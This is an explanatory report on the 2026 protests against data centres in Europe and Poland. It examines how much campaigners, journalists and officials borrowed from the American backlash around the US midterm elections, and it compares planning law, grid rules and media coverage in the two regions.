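American and European advice on planning disputes is very similar. In its German guide, AlgorithmWatch advises European groups to meet councillors before construction begins, ask who approved what, and insist on public hearings. An American campaigner would recognise these tactics from Tucson. But the guide draws on disputes in Spain and Ireland, and anyone who has fought a motorway or an incinerator would probably give the same advice.

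The Amsterdam occupation has European precedents in Zeewolde and in Ende Gelände's occupations of coal mines. Occupations, like the blockades and sabotage that Turki mentions, would hurt American campaigners who need rural conservatives' support at a zoning hearing.

Europeans have not reproduced the American national election campaign. The Irish attempt in the 2024 general election came closest, but it did not win a moratorium. There is no sign of a European counterpart to Sherrod Brown's advertisements in Ohio or the contest for Georgia's utility commission. European local politics can work in much the same way as American local politics, however, since voters in Zeewolde punished the supporters of a data centre before voters in Cascade Locks did.

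### The complaints they share

According to Data Center Watch's first report, American groups most often mention higher utility bills, water, noise, property values and lost green space. Stop Dirty Data Centres lists all of these harms except property values, which would be an awkward cause for a coalition that also complains about rising rents.

Both movements argue that data centres create few jobs in return for generous public support. The European coalition adds that the AI services run in them destroy jobs elsewhere. Europeans also had their own evidence on household bills. The Irish research stops in 2023, so the costs it describes arose mostly before the American backlash.

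Some of the closest parallels concern secrecy. In Tucson, residents were angry about non-disclosure agreements, and Zeewolde's officials had kept Meta's name from residents. According to AlgorithmWatch, Spanish journalists had to search planning and licensing files to find out how much water and power Amazon's sites would use. Fabian Halfer, an urban researcher at the Berlin protest, told Turki that getting information about data centres took "a lot of forensic research". The European complaint extends to EU law. SOMO recounts that the journalists' group Investigate Europe found Microsoft had successfully lobbied the EU to classify important information about data centres as confidential.

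None of this is good evidence of borrowing. Cooling systems are as loud in Buckinghamshire as in Virginia, and people who live next to one can object to the noise without having heard American complaints. A distinctive phrase or statistic that appeared first in the United States and then in European leaflets would be better evidence, but the coalition's own text contains no American statistics or cases.

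### The complaints that differ

Some of the European arguments would make little sense in the United States, above all the objection to depending on American companies. Green Web Foundation's *The Case for a Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe* extends this objection to colocation firms, which rent out space for other people's servers, because they give priority to the largest cloud providers, most of them American. Americans may resent the same companies, but for other reasons.

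Europeans also argue that data centres take electricity connections away from housing. The coalition claims that developers have delayed new homes or left them empty because data centres took the available grid capacity first, and it links to a London Assembly report. The industry's lawyers agree that connections are scarce. Slaughter and May's *Power and Place*, a legal guide to building data centres in seven European countries, calls access to power the greatest constraint in all seven and describes long queues.

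Leitmotiv found that Dutch data centres leave most of their capacity unused, and according to SOMO this is capacity they have reserved on the grid. If SOMO is right, this argument is stronger, because some of the power that homes lack is under contract but unused. Operators would answer that they reserve capacity for peaks and future customers, though neither use helps a family waiting for a flat.

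Climate commitments matter more in Europe, partly because EU law requires the bloc to reach net-zero greenhouse-gas emissions by 2050. Campaigners can therefore ask the Commission how its data-centre plan fits its own law. In a report cited by Thorne and colleagues, the Shift Project, a French organisation that studies the move away from fossil fuels, found that France's planned data centres conflict with the need to electrify other parts of the economy. In the United States, the climate argument appeals mainly to the left. Data Center Watch found that left-wing opponents tend to talk about the environment and conservatives about tax breaks, while both worry about the grid.

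Military use is a prominent European complaint. Caro Weber of Interventionistische Linke asked in Berlin whether the servers there would run automated weapon systems, and said there was "zero democratic control" over what data centres do. The subject also arises in the United States, where the disputed project in Ypsilanti Township involves Los Alamos, a nuclear-weapons laboratory, but military use is not among the common themes in Data Center Watch's account.

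### What Weber said in Berlin

Weber made the most direct European reference to an American model when she described the Berlin protest as the beginning of "a wider movement, like the one we saw in the US". She was speaking three days after the midterms, at a picket of a dozen people, and was plainly expressing a hope. The Americans had shown that opposition to data centres could grow large, and she wanted the same to happen in Germany.

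In her statement, she did not identify anything her group had learned to do from Americans. She said the aim was to make powerful corporations "a bit frightened", which a German radical-left network could aim to do without American advice. The Danish group in Holbæk came closer to naming a tactic when it cited American states' moratoriums, but only as proof that governments could impose them.

European campaigners had access to American advice. Commons Library's *How to Stop a Data Centre*, an online collection of resources for campaigners, includes a policy toolkit from the AI Now Institute, labelled "USA". The toolkit is mainly for people fighting projects at the local and state level in the United States, so Europeans could take ideas from it but would have to find their own legal routes. Thorne was a partner in an early video call for people researching and resisting data centres around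 the world, according to Computer Says Maybe's *Data Center Research and Resistance Network Meet-up*. She probably heard about American campaigns there, if she had not already read about them.

The strongest argument that the American movement served as a model is that it gave European campaigners confidence. A campaigner in Berlin or Holbæk could point to hundreds of American communities and more than $300 billion of disrupted projects, and argue that opposition works. This could have brought people into existing groups and made a moratorium sound less extreme. Such encouragement is a real influence, but it is hard to measure, and most European organisers on record explain their decisions with European examples.

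### Why copying is difficult

American towns and counties decide most permits, so a few hundred angry residents can put great pressure on the handful of people who vote on a rezoning. Data Center Watch points out that even a supportive White House has limited control over local delays. European councils have power too, but national governments can override or hurry them, as Britain's did when it approved the data centre in Buckinghamshire.

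For European groups, protecting the planning process may be more urgent than winning a moratorium. American officials use moratoriums to gain time to write rules, but many European opponents already have that time. The Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones FAQ*, which argues for faster approval in selected areas, cites the Commission's finding that permits and environmental approvals in Europe often take more than 48 months. The 12-month limit in the Commission's proposal would cut that time by about three-quarters. Halfer told Turki that the planning process was the bottleneck at which communities could still make a difference.

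Electricity is also regulated differently. In much of the United States a single utility serves an area, and a state commission must approve its prices and sometimes its contracts with large customers. That gave opponents of Project Blue a public hearing on the data centre's power supply. Arizona and Georgia elect their commissioners, but Europeans don't elect their energy regulators. In Europe a grid operator usually handles connections as a technical matter. Rogers and colleagues note that Ireland's operator was making an engineering judgement when it stopped connecting data centres around Dublin. About five years later, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a similar pause in grid connections, along with an audit.

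The differences between party systems may be the biggest obstacle. Data Center Watch found that, in districts with large proposed projects, 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed them were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. An American candidate can break with the party on such an issue and still win its primary. In many European countries the party controls the list of candidates, which makes it harder for them to break with it. Opposition to data centres also follows party lines more closely in Europe, as the German parties' split over AlgorithmWatch's petition showed.

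Election law limits the coalition too. Global Action Plan is a charity, and British charities may not support a party or candidate. American charities face a similar ban, but super PACs and other political committees can support parties or candidates instead. There was also no Europe-wide election in November 2026, as the next European Parliament election is not until 2029.

### Do moratoriums stop data centres?

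Before the protests, Turki wrote that American opponents had "proved moratoriums effective". But a moratorium applies only to the area it covers, and developers can move. The AI Now Institute describes a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, and still affected the same people's air and water. Superior adopted its one-year pause after Google had proposed a $2 billion data centre in Hermantown, just over the border in Minnesota, but Superior's council has no power over what is built there.

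The institute proposes a national moratorium, which would stop developers from moving to a weaker district next door. The European coalition's demand for pauses at local, national and European level follows the same logic. Such pauses would stop a company from playing Dublin off against Milan, but not from building in countries that did not take part. They would also need agreement from governments that are trying to attract data centres, whereas a township in Ohio does not have to persuade 27 national governments.

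Developers can also wait, or return with a different plan. In Virginia, DC Blox withdrew a $500 million project near Richmond in November 2024. Three months later it proposed a building a third of the size on the same site, farther from homes. That was a partial success for the neighbours, as Project Blue's new cooling system was for its opponents. Such results are defeats for opponents who want no data centres at all, but those who want better ones can be fairly pleased.

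The lasting effect of a moratorium depends on the rules officials write before it ends. Singapore used its pause to become more selective about new data centres. Ireland replaced its pause with rules that campaigners are now challenging in court. Rogers and colleagues report a forecast that data centres will use 31% of Irish electricity by 2034, up from 23% in 2025.

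## How did Polish commentators and campaigners read the American example?

Michał Duszczyk wrote the Rzeczpospolita article that connected the American vote with the protest in Warsaw. Its claim that the American wave could reach Poland was a forecast, because the article appeared at 5 a.m. on Friday 6 November, eleven hours before the demonstration was due to begin outside the Sejm, the lower house of the Polish parliament. The newspaper updated it at 12:03, still about four hours before the scheduled start.

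### Duszczyk's article

The article's titles are bolder than its first sentence. The headline says that the revolt against AI "influenced" the American elections and that Poles are starting to protest "too". The title in the browser tab goes further and says the wave from the US is "reaching the Sejm". The first sentence says only that the wave may have had a significant effect on the vote and may reach Poland. But a few lines down, a list of what readers will learn includes how opposition to AI infrastructure influenced the results. Editors often write headlines and summaries, so the inconsistency may not be Duszczyk's.

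Rzeczpospolita also used two versions of the headline, one about a revolt against AI and one about a revolt against data centres. The difference matters because people in Ohio could vote against a data centre without having an opinion about AI.

Duszczyk covers the European days of action first, then the residents near Warsaw, and only then the United States, under a heading that says America is against AI. The article does not describe anyone in Poland who joined a campaign because of what Americans had done. Duszczyk writes that people in Poland are already submitting petitions "in response" to the European coalition's demand. Duszczyk also describes that demand as a ban on permits, although the coalition, in the sentence quoted from its website, asks for a moratorium.

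Duszczyk concludes that Polish politicians "cannot marginalise" the movement. This is easier to defend than the headline, because it does not depend on why the Democrats won Congress. The lopsided local votes in the US are enough to show a mayor the risk of ignoring people who live near a building site. Duszczyk instead relies on weaker evidence, mainly four winning candidates and the exit poll in which AI and data centres were supposedly "key" for 56% of voters. Marx (2026), in *Un voto contro gli eccessi dell’industria tecnologica*, a column for the Italian weekly Internazionale, translates the same answer as "decisive or very important", which is closer to what NBC asked.

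Duszczyk then asks whether AI and its infrastructure could have been among the deciding factors in the election, and replies that experts say "definitely yes". The article next cites campaigners from the Irreplaceable Action Fund. One of them, Phil Aroneanu, called the vote an earthquake for AI policy and blamed the Republicans' defeat on seven companies, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta. Aroneanu is a climate activist who was celebrating the result, not an independent expert on its causes, though he may be right that voters resented these companies. Two days earlier, Hashim had concluded in Transformer that it was not an AI election.

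Marx does help to explain Aroneanu's claim that Big Tech spent more than $700 million on the midterms. Marx writes that Elon Musk alone spent more than $400 million trying to save the Republicans, above all in Texas. Musk's company SpaceX is on Aroneanu's list of seven. If Aroneanu counted Musk's money, it made up more than half of the total, and Musk has many political interests besides data centres.

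The protest took place that afternoon, as announced. This does not confirm the forecast, because the organisers had already planned the protest and would have held it however Americans voted on Tuesday.

### Polish coverage since July

Polish readers had been hearing about American opposition for months. In mid-July, Banasiak's *Polska cieszy się jak dziecko, a ci blokują na rok*, on the technology site Telepolis.pl, contrasted a Poland that "rejoices like a child" over new data centres with New York, which was blocking them for a year. Later that month, the same site's *Masowe protesty wymierzone w centra danych. Jedna rzecz zaskakuje* reported that data centres had "united Americans", since voters of both parties criticised them and few people wanted to live near one. The first headline reads as if Poles had not yet thought of objecting, though some near Warsaw had been objecting for years.

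By September this picture was out of date. Rzeczpospolita's *Opór wobec centrów danych. Coraz więcej Polaków mówi „nie”* (2026), also by Duszczyk, appeared on 21 September, six weeks before the American vote. It reports that protests are "flooding" the area around Warsaw and spreading across the country. Its cautionary examples from abroad are Ireland, Denmark, Chile and the English town of Slough, which has Europe's largest cluster of data centres. Slough residents had signed a petition complaining that heat from the buildings made summers worse.

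Some figures in the September article should be treated with caution. It cites a report that data centres helped raise Irish electricity bills by €1.4 billion, about twice the €715 million that Friends of the Earth Ireland's research found for households up to 2023. It also says data centres running on fossil fuels emit more than 105 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The whole world emits roughly 40 billion, so Duszczyk probably meant million.

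Several AI companies refused to comment officially to Rzeczpospolita but admitted off the record that local opposition was growing and could slow investment in computing power, as moratoriums abroad had shown. So at least some of the industry in Poland was taking foreign moratoriums seriously before the midterms. Rzeczpospolita does not report which countries the companies had in mind.

Duszczyk's two articles in Rzeczpospolita give some evidence that the American result amplified the issue, at least in the press. Both discuss Piaseczno and Michałowice. The September article was about Polish residents and a threat to Polish investment, while the November headline, three days after the American vote, was about the American revolt. Duszczyk already knew about American opposition, since the November article links to an older story on mass protests there. The election made that opposition more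 newsworthy. But Rzeczpospolita had covered the residents before the election, so it might well have covered the Warsaw protest anyway.

Euronews made the same connection for Polish readers a little earlier. On the morning after the vote, its *Wybory połówkowe w USA i sprzeciw wobec centrów danych* (2026) said that opposition to data centres was helping the Democrats. On 5 November, its *Europejskie organizacje żądają moratorium na energochłonne centra danych* (2026) said that activists were carrying the revolt to Europe after the midterms. The second article is the Polish version of one that Euronews published in many languages, so it shows what Poles could read that day but is not a separate Polish judgement.

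### The gigafactory

The main concern in the September article was the EU-backed AI gigafactory that the Polish government wants to host. Duszczyk said in Rzeczpospolita that there was an enormous risk of the gigafactory meeting the same resistance as ordinary data centres. Bids to the EU were due six days after the protest outside the Sejm.

Supporters see the gigafactory as a matter of independence. Paweł Rożyński, a columnist for the same newspaper, presented it as a chance for Poland to stop being a technological subcontractor and build digital sovereignty, though he warned of three traps. The independence argument makes the gigafactory harder to oppose than a building for Microsoft. A campaigner in Amsterdam can attack a data centre as American infrastructure, but supporters in Poland can use the same worry about American companies as a reason to build the gigafactory.

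Maya Ozbayoglu, an activist from Toruń with Pause AI, said a gigafactory was a "giga-responsibility". She asked the digital ministry to start a public debate on how to develop and use AI safely, and called for steps towards an international agreement. She objects to what the computers might do, so moving the gigafactory away from houses would not resolve her objection.

A Danish estimate in the article suggests that a gigafactory would put limited strain on Poland's national grid. The Danish national centre for AI in society calculated that a single gigafactory could raise Denmark's electricity consumption by about 1.5%. Denmark uses around 36 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, so the increase would be roughly 0.5 TWh. Poland uses about 173 TWh a year, going by the article's comparison with world demand, so the same gigafactory would add about 0.3%. The local grid could still be strained, but a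 campaign based on national electricity bills would have a weaker case in Poland than in Ireland, where data centres take a much larger share of the supply.

### Energetyczna Street, Piaseczno

The initiative Stop Serwerowni Piaseczno ("Stop the Server Farms in Piaseczno") called the Warsaw protest. Its members live near a data centre under construction in Energetyczna Street, on the site of the former Unitra-Polkolor electronics works. The developer is Sien Real, part of the construction group Budimex. According to Rzeczpospolita, the building will draw more than 70 MW, almost as much as the Microsoft campus in Amsterdam, and will stand 35 metres from the nearest home. Running at full power all year, it would use about 0.6 TWh, slightly more than the gigafactory in the Danish estimate.

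The data centre will have 49 diesel generators for power cuts, and tanks for about 1.3 million litres of fuel. A large generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so full tanks would run the whole site for about three days. Residents worry about noise, exhaust fumes, water and the stored fuel. They also fear fire and sabotage, because a data centre is critical infrastructure.

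The generators would normally stand idle, so the cooling would be the more constant source of noise. Residents told Rzeczpospolita that there could be as many as 112 coolers, each with a sound power of up to 92 or 93 decibels. Sound power measures what a machine gives off, which is much more than a neighbour hears. By the usual formula for open ground, one such cooler would produce about 54 decibels at 35 metres, a little quieter than normal conversation. Most of the 112 would be farther away, and walls or screens could block some of the noise, but together they could be much louder than one. The residents' fear of a constant hum is reasonable, and a noise study could test it.

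The protesters were angriest about how they found out. Sawka (2026) tells the story through Grzegorz Rudowski, one of the protest's organisers, in *Napięcie w Piasecznie. Dlaczego centra danych powstają właśnie tu?*, an article for the weekly Polityka. First, workers cut down the big trees. Rudowski thought the site might be for a water intake and stopped worrying for a while. Then a fence went up, and neighbours went from house to house asking what was behind it. Eventually somebody found the documents on the municipality's website.

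The municipality had listed the project in its Public Information Bulletin, the online register that Polish public bodies must keep, as a "centre for electronic commerce services and data processing services". The description was accurate in a way, but few people would have pictured a building with more than a hundred coolers. Rudowski asked Sawka who reads the bulletin in their free time. By then the building was certain to go ahead, with work due to finish in 2029.

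In mid-September, about seven weeks before Americans voted, residents demonstrated in Piaseczno. They talked about round-the-clock noise, water shortages and the value of their houses, as Super Express' *Ludziom pod Warszawą zabraknie wody przez wielką serwerownię?* reported. They also raised money for legal help, asked Prime Minister Donald Tusk to step in and collected signatures to remove the deputy mayor. Polish mayors appoint their deputies, so a petition can only put pressure on the mayor, and voters cannot recall a deputy as the residents of Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled their port officials.

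Kasprzak (2026), in *Centrum danych w Piasecznie. Mieszkańcy protestują*, an article for the left-wing magazine Krytyka Polityczna, describes how some residents of Piaseczno protested against a data centre while others defended the investment. One placard said that AI would not pay people's bills, and another read "Artificial intelligence, real exploitation". Criticism of AI itself was therefore part of the local campaign before the midterms.

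At the end of September the residents met the developer and the municipality. Super Express' *„Do dymisji!” Gorąco na spotkaniu w sprawie data center pod Piasecznem* describes a meeting that lasted for hours, where people in the audience shouted "Resign!". The developer tried for about an hour to get through a presentation, then gave up and handed over the microphone. Its representatives then answered questions about rainwater, noise and the site's real power, and something like a conversation began. The residents were angriest with their own local authority. Officials said they had followed the law and published the information, and the audience replied that they had failed.

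People in Piaseczno, Tucson and Zeewolde were all angry that they had learned of data centre plans late. In Piaseczno, felled trees, then a fence, then an obscure entry in a register explain that anger well enough without any American example.

### Michałowice and the other disputes

According to Rzeczpospolita, residents of Michałowice, a municipality just outside Warsaw, have spent four years trying to block a data-centre campus near their homes in the village of Reguły. They must have started around 2022, the year Meta gave up on its Dutch project and well before American opposition became a national movement.

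They have also won a promise from the developer. The newspaper reported in September that, according to preliminary declarations, the developer would move the buildings farther from housing. DC Blox's neighbours won a similar concession in Virginia. The promise in Reguły was not yet final, and in November the residents were still trying to stop the project.

Piaseczno has a second dispute. Super Express' *Kolejne data center pod Warszawą. Mieszkańcy nic nie wiedzieli* reports plans for another data centre there, with a road that was to cut into residents' plots. Interia Biznes' *W Polsce są plany na budowę kolejnych centrów danych* reports protests in the municipality against two projects, Sien and LF1, and says the lack of Polish rules makes the conflict harder to resolve.

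| Place | Dispute | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reguły, in Michałowice | Campus near homes | Four years of opposition; developer has provisionally agreed to move the buildings |
| Energetyczna Street, Piaseczno | More than 70MW, 35 metres from a home | Under construction, due to finish in 2029 |
| Elsewhere in Piaseczno | Second data centre | Residents found out in September |
| Mory, near Warsaw | Building whose notice mentions only a transformer station | Under construction; a member of parliament is asking questions |
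| Nowa Wieś and Kajetany, near Warsaw | Planned data centres | Protests by September |
| Bielsko-Biała and Domiechowice | Planned data centres | Street protests in summer |

All of these disputes began before 3 November. The opposition extended beyond the suburbs of Warsaw, to Bielsko-Biała in the far south and Domiechowice, near the coal-mining town of Bełchatów. Duszczyk's "wave" had reached Poland some time before the article predicted its arrival.

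### What the Warsaw protesters said

Magdalena Potocka, who founded Stop Serwerowni Piaseczno, told WP Finanse (*Protest przeciwko centrom danych. Polakom się "ulało". Wielki roast AI*, 2026) that the group was not against technology and knew that some things could not be stopped, but that she wanted data centre construction brought under control. She said Poland had no national rules for data centres, while a Sejm deregulation committee was discussing how to make them even easier to build.

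Tomasz Ciechomski of the Association of Active Neighbours (SAS) made a similar case. His group started the Polish petition on Petycjeonline.com and joined the demonstration. He told Rzeczpospolita that the aim was not to stop Poland's technological development or damage its digital sovereignty. He argued that the industry needed rules that removed the causes of the protests if it was to grow, because the costs could not be local while the profits were global. He also wanted someone to analyse how data centres affected other businesses in the same region.

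This position is more moderate than the European coalition's demand for an immediate moratorium, though the two are compatible if a pause gives officials time to write rules. Some of the neighbours wanted more. One woman from Piaseczno told WP Finanse that she wanted the construction stopped for good and was not interested in a smaller data centre.

None of these statements mentions the United States, which suggests that the speakers did not think they needed the American example to persuade a Polish audience. Ciechomski was plainly trying to reassure people who might see the protest as hostile to progress, and comparing it to an American revolt against AI would not have helped. The omission is weak evidence about what the speakers knew, since reporters were asking them about Piaseczno and Polish law, and Ciechomski could have followed the American county votes closely without mentioning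 them.

The slogans are a slightly better test of borrowing. According to WP Finanse, the crowd chanted "Zużywacie megawaty, zabieracie nam etaty" ("You use up megawatts, you take away our jobs"). This rhymes in Polish but not in English, so somebody in Poland almost certainly wrote it. Rzeczpospolita's *Centra danych rosną w Polsce. Inwestycje budzą protesty i pytania o przepisy* (2026) quotes another chant, "Electricity for people, not for bots!" It could be a translation, but it is so simple that anyone could have come up with it.

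The first chant is about jobs, and the protest soon moved well beyond data centres. WP Finanse reports that the organisers had meant the demonstration to be about regulation, but that it quickly turned into an attack on AI. It put the crowd at several dozen, while the Associated Press put it at about 100. A speaker who introduced herself as a programmer said that her employer used AI to shift blame onto workers, and that people could no longer fight for better pay because managers threatened to replace them. Emilia Misiewicz of the artists' collective Ratujmy Twórczość ("Let's Save Creativity") complained about a large advertisement in central Warsaw with an AI-generated glass bottle, and asked why nobody had simply photographed a real one.

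Poles were also campaigning over AI and jobs before the midterms, so the programmer and the artists at the Sejm were joining an argument already under way in Warsaw. On 7 September, around 30 humanoid and four-legged robots marched in circles and waved flags outside the digital affairs ministry. The social movement Democratism organised the stunt to demand a public debate on how automation should change the labour market (IntelliNews, *Robots march in Warsaw calling for AI rules and job protections*, 2026).

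If the Polish protesters had an outside model, it was more likely the European coalition than the American backlash. They marched on the date the coalition chose, as part of its programme. The coalition also gave residents of one Warsaw suburb a reason to protest outside parliament on the same day as people in other countries.

### The industry's answer

Before the demonstration, Piotr Kowalski, the managing director of the Polish data-centre association, made the industry's case to a Sejm group on investment. According to Rzeczpospolita, he said that data centres were the basis of cloud computing, AI and online shopping, and that online banking, telemedicine and electronic government services would be impossible without them.

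Kowalski is right that Poland needs data centres, but few of the protesters deny it. Around 45 already operate in and near Warsaw, and most have attracted much less attention than the one in Energetyczna Street. The need for online banking does not explain why a building with 49 generators has to be 35 metres from somebody's house. Sawka writes more bluntly that data centres do not really bother Poles until one goes up next door and uses their water and electricity. This is the ordinary "not in my backyard" attitude, though residents in Piaseczno do live very close to the data centre.

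Ciechomski blames the planning rules. He told Rzeczpospolita that a developer can build a data centre on land meant for services, as if it were an office, a warehouse or telecommunications equipment. Neighbours usually don't learn what it is until construction starts. If he is right, the late discovery in Piaseczno was a predictable result of the law. That would also explain how the municipality could say it had followed every procedure.

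### What officials did about Piaseczno and Mory

In Piaseczno, the municipality issued the permit and defended it. Potocka's group asked the municipality's representatives for another meeting and received a refusal on 4 November, the day after the American vote and two days before the protest. The officials had probably made up their minds earlier, but the timing does not suggest that the news from Ohio had frightened them.

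The residents had asked Prime Minister Tusk for help by September. On 6 November they were still calling for him to intervene and for the state to check the permits, according to Duszczyk. Two weeks later, Rzeczpospolita reported that the development ministry was working on better laws for data centres. New rules could help other towns in future, but they would probably come too late for Piaseczno, because a new planning law does not normally cancel an existing permit.

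Even a member of parliament could find out little about the site in Mory, according to the same article. The yellow notice on its fence describes a transformer station "with accompanying infrastructure". Adam Luboński, an MP from the centrist party Polska 2050, wrote to Mariusz Frankowski, the central government's governor for the province. He asked whether the project had gone through a full environmental assessment, how it would affect groundwater and what part neighbouring landowners had played in the permit process.

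A law firm replied on behalf of the developer, Mory DC One, and its Dutch shareholder, Switch Datacenters. The lawyers wrote that the high-voltage cables would run underground and the generators would start only in a power cut, which happened in the area once every few years. They added that the cooling system would not use drinking water, and that the regional environmental authority had approved the project after getting all the necessary opinions.

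These answers may all be true, but Luboński had put his questions to a public official. In April he wrote again to ask why Frankowski had not replied himself, whether he had met the developer's representatives and whether he had checked the lawyers' claims. By 20 November, Luboński had received no answer.

Luboński told Rzeczpospolita that a modern economy and ordinary internet users need data centres, but that nobody should treat them as mere office equipment when they use so much electricity and water. He thinks developers must consult local communities. Ciechomski takes a similar position, and both base the argument on Polish planning law.

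Consultation could also conflict with the government's aim of speeding up investment. Rzeczpospolita included that aim, along with putting the law in order, in a second title for its article. Potocka objected to speeding up investment on 6 November, when she complained about the deregulation committee. A faster procedure would leave residents even less time to discover that an "electronic commerce" centre is a data centre, unless the new law also requires developers to call it one.

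## How did journalists, industry and politicians elsewhere use the American result?

Outside Poland, journalists mostly used the American result as background to the European protests, and few wrote that it had caused them. Politicians and companies made even less use of it in the month that followed. Britain's government announced a new policy on data centres six days before Americans voted, so it was not a response to the result.

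### How news outlets worded the link

The coverage mixes the claim that opposition to data centres helped the Democrats win with the claim that their win helped the European protests. Headline writers made their boldest claims about the American election. Most reporters were careful, or at least vague, about whether it had affected Europe.

Some outlets left the United States out of the headline and summary. One was the technology site TechRadar, which published Hale's (2026) *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition* on the first day of the protests. Xinhua attributed the backlash to concern about resources in its headline. Turki's preview of 4 November also had a purely European headline, but the article used American moratoriums as proof that opposition works, so headlines are a poor guide to how much the American example mattered to reporters.

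The Associated Press's *Protesters break into Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam* (2026) says the demonstrations "come days after" midterms that brought in Democrats who had promised to clamp down on data centres. The order of events is correct, and the wording implies nothing about cause. The sentence appears in the eighth paragraph, after the break-in, the police and Microsoft's reply, and also mentions resistance around the world.

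DatacenterDynamics (DCD), a trade publication for the data-centre industry, also placed the protests after the midterms, but in more suggestive words. In its summary of *Two days of anti-data center protests planned across Europe*, DCD wrote that the days of action "follow anti-data center midterms in the US". "Follow" may mean only "come after", though many readers will take it to mean "result from". "Anti-data center midterms" is bolder, because it defines a whole election by an issue that about 3% of voters ranked first. The phrase makes more sense for DCD's readers, who build and run data centres and had just lost almost every local vote on them. DCD had covered those votes on 4 November.

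The newspaper European Pravda summarised the Guardian's preview of the protests for Ukrainian readers, and InternetUA republished the summary in *Активісти по всій Європі готуються до дводенних акцій протесту проти дата-центрів* (2026). European Pravda reported that opponents of data centres were among the biggest winners in the Democratic Party, and mentioned this alongside the European plans without connecting the two. Several such candidates did win, so the claim is easy to defend, but most kinds of Democrat won in the landslide.

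Bloomberg also drew a parallel, according to InternetUA's *У кількох країнах Європи відбулися протести проти будівництва дата-центрів для ШІ* (2026), which relays a summary by the news agency Ukrinform. In that account, protest was growing in the United States too, and data centres had been one of the key factors in the midterms. The exit polls do not really support calling them "key". The word "too" presents the American protests as parallel to the European ones, not as a precursor to them.

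Turki went further about the United States, writing on 6 November that the backlash had contributed to the Republicans' losses, but did not extend the argument to Europe. On the timing of the protests, Turki pointed to EU policy, writing that they "come as the EU weighs" the Commission's plan to speed up permits. The Associated Press had used almost the same phrase about the midterms. Turki also cited Corporate Europe Observatory's count of 367 lobbying meetings on data-centre policy before the Commission published its proposal.

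Euronews made the strongest claim about Europe. On 5 November, it summarised its story on the coming protests by writing that, after the midterms, campaigners "bring the data centre backlash to Europe". This implies that Europe did not already have a backlash, but people there had earlier fought data centres planned by Apple in Athenry and Meta in Zeewolde.

Euronews described the election differently in different languages. Euronews' *US midterm elections shows backlash to AI data centres* (2026) was the English version of a story by Pascale Davies. The German version, Euronews' *US-Zwischenwahlen* (2026), came out less than two minutes later, and in its headline the Democrats win "with a course against AI data centres". On 6 November, the English version of another story, Euronews' *Data centre backlash* (2026), had a headline question about which AI companies the midterms had hit. In the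 headline of the French version, Euronews' *La fronde contre les centres de données favorise les démocrates aux midterms* (2026), the revolt "favours" the Democrats. Each pair is one story in two languages, so the stronger claims probably came from whoever wrote the headlines and not from extra evidence.

### Did the election bring the protests more attention?

The American result probably brought the European protests some coverage. The British days of action in February are a rough comparison, since they got international coverage without an election to follow. Computer Weekly previewed them, as did Reuters, which described them as part of "a growing international backlash" in a story carried by The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. Reporters were therefore already presenting such protests as part of something global eight months before the midterms.

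Coverage was much wider in November than in February. The Associated Press, Bloomberg, the Guardian, Xinhua and Euronews all reported on the protests, and Ukrainian sites relayed the Guardian's and Bloomberg's reports. But the event had also grown, from twelve supporting organisations in February to more than 100 in November. The biggest event in February drew hundreds of people, while the November march in Dublin drew about 2,000. A protest of that size would have got more attention in any week of the year.

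The Amsterdam occupation, the other obvious explanation for the coverage, can't account for stories that appeared before it. The Guardian and Euronews previewed the protests on 5 November, the day before the occupation. The Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's preview lists only one planned event in Amsterdam, an "educational action" near a future data centre. DCD also described the protests as upcoming. All three outlets mentioned the midterms. An editor deciding that week whether to cover a protest against data centres would have known that the subject was already in the news, so an effect of the election is most likely in these previews.

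From Friday afternoon, the headlines were about Amsterdam. The Associated Press led with the break-in, the crane and the flares. Ukrinform later put the number of people who had got onto the site at about 500, far more than in most other accounts and more than twice the number of arrests. Without the occupation, the midterms might have taken up a larger share of the weekend's coverage, but there would probably have been less coverage overall.

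Italy's national demonstration in Milan would be a fairer comparison than the British days, because it took place less than a month before the vote. If foreign news organisations largely ignored Milan and then covered Dublin and Helsinki, the election would look more important. Even then, the Irish and Finnish marches had the advantage of being part of a Europe-wide event.

An effect on turnout is harder to find. No figures show whether more people signed up for the marches after 3 November. On 5 November Owen Espley, the coalition's coordinator, told Jahangir that the coalition had 85 actions planned "and counting", and the next day The Irish Times reported almost 100. If both numbers are right, groups added about a dozen actions at the last minute, and the American news may have encouraged some of them. But local groups often register late, and one of the figures may be rounded.

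Finland, where about 1,300 people rallied in Helsinki alone, also had a recent local reason for protest. In September Google announced that it would invest €13 billion there, its largest investment ever in Europe, to expand one data centre and build two more. According to a Bloomberg story relayed by InternetUA, Finns had been turning against such projects after Google's builders felled forest, stripped the topsoil and laid roads at one site before the environmental assessment was complete. Google's projects probably drew more people to the Helsinki rally than Sherrod Brown's victory in Ohio did.

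### Politicians, investors and American campaigners

There is no clear example of a European politician outside Poland citing the American result in the month after the vote. Katharina Dröge, a German Green, had warned in August, before the vote, that uncontrolled construction could bring American-style conflict.

When The Ecologist asked Irish politicians about data centres three weeks after the midterms, they talked about Ireland rather than the American result. Alexander (2026), in *'Completely lacking in teeth'*, quotes Paul Murphy, a left-wing member of the Irish parliament's AI committee, who said that data centres had taken all the renewable capacity added to the grid since 2017. Brid Smith, a former member of parliament from the same political alliance, recalled introducing a bill in 2021, five years before the midterms, to ban new data centres, along with terminals for importing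 liquefied gas and other new fossil-fuel infrastructure.

Investors reacted to the vote, but mainly to its effects in the United States. Goldman Sachs's warning about moratoriums, issued the morning after the vote, concerned American capacity. Microsoft and Pure DC responded to the Amsterdam protesters by talking about the site, the law and people's safety.

Companies have little reason to make the comparison in public. If a developer warned of an American-style revolt in Europe, campaigners would quote the warning as proof that they were winning. Several AI companies admitted only off the record to Rzeczpospolita in September that local opposition could slow investment. Others may have said similar things to ministers in private, so the lack of public warnings does not show that the industry was unconcerned.

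No leading American group is documented as welcoming the European days of action. Those groups had an election result to celebrate that week, so little can be inferred from their silence. American interest came mainly from journalists, including Jahangir, who interviewed the organisers for the American site Tech Policy Press.

### Writers and organisers who saw separate causes

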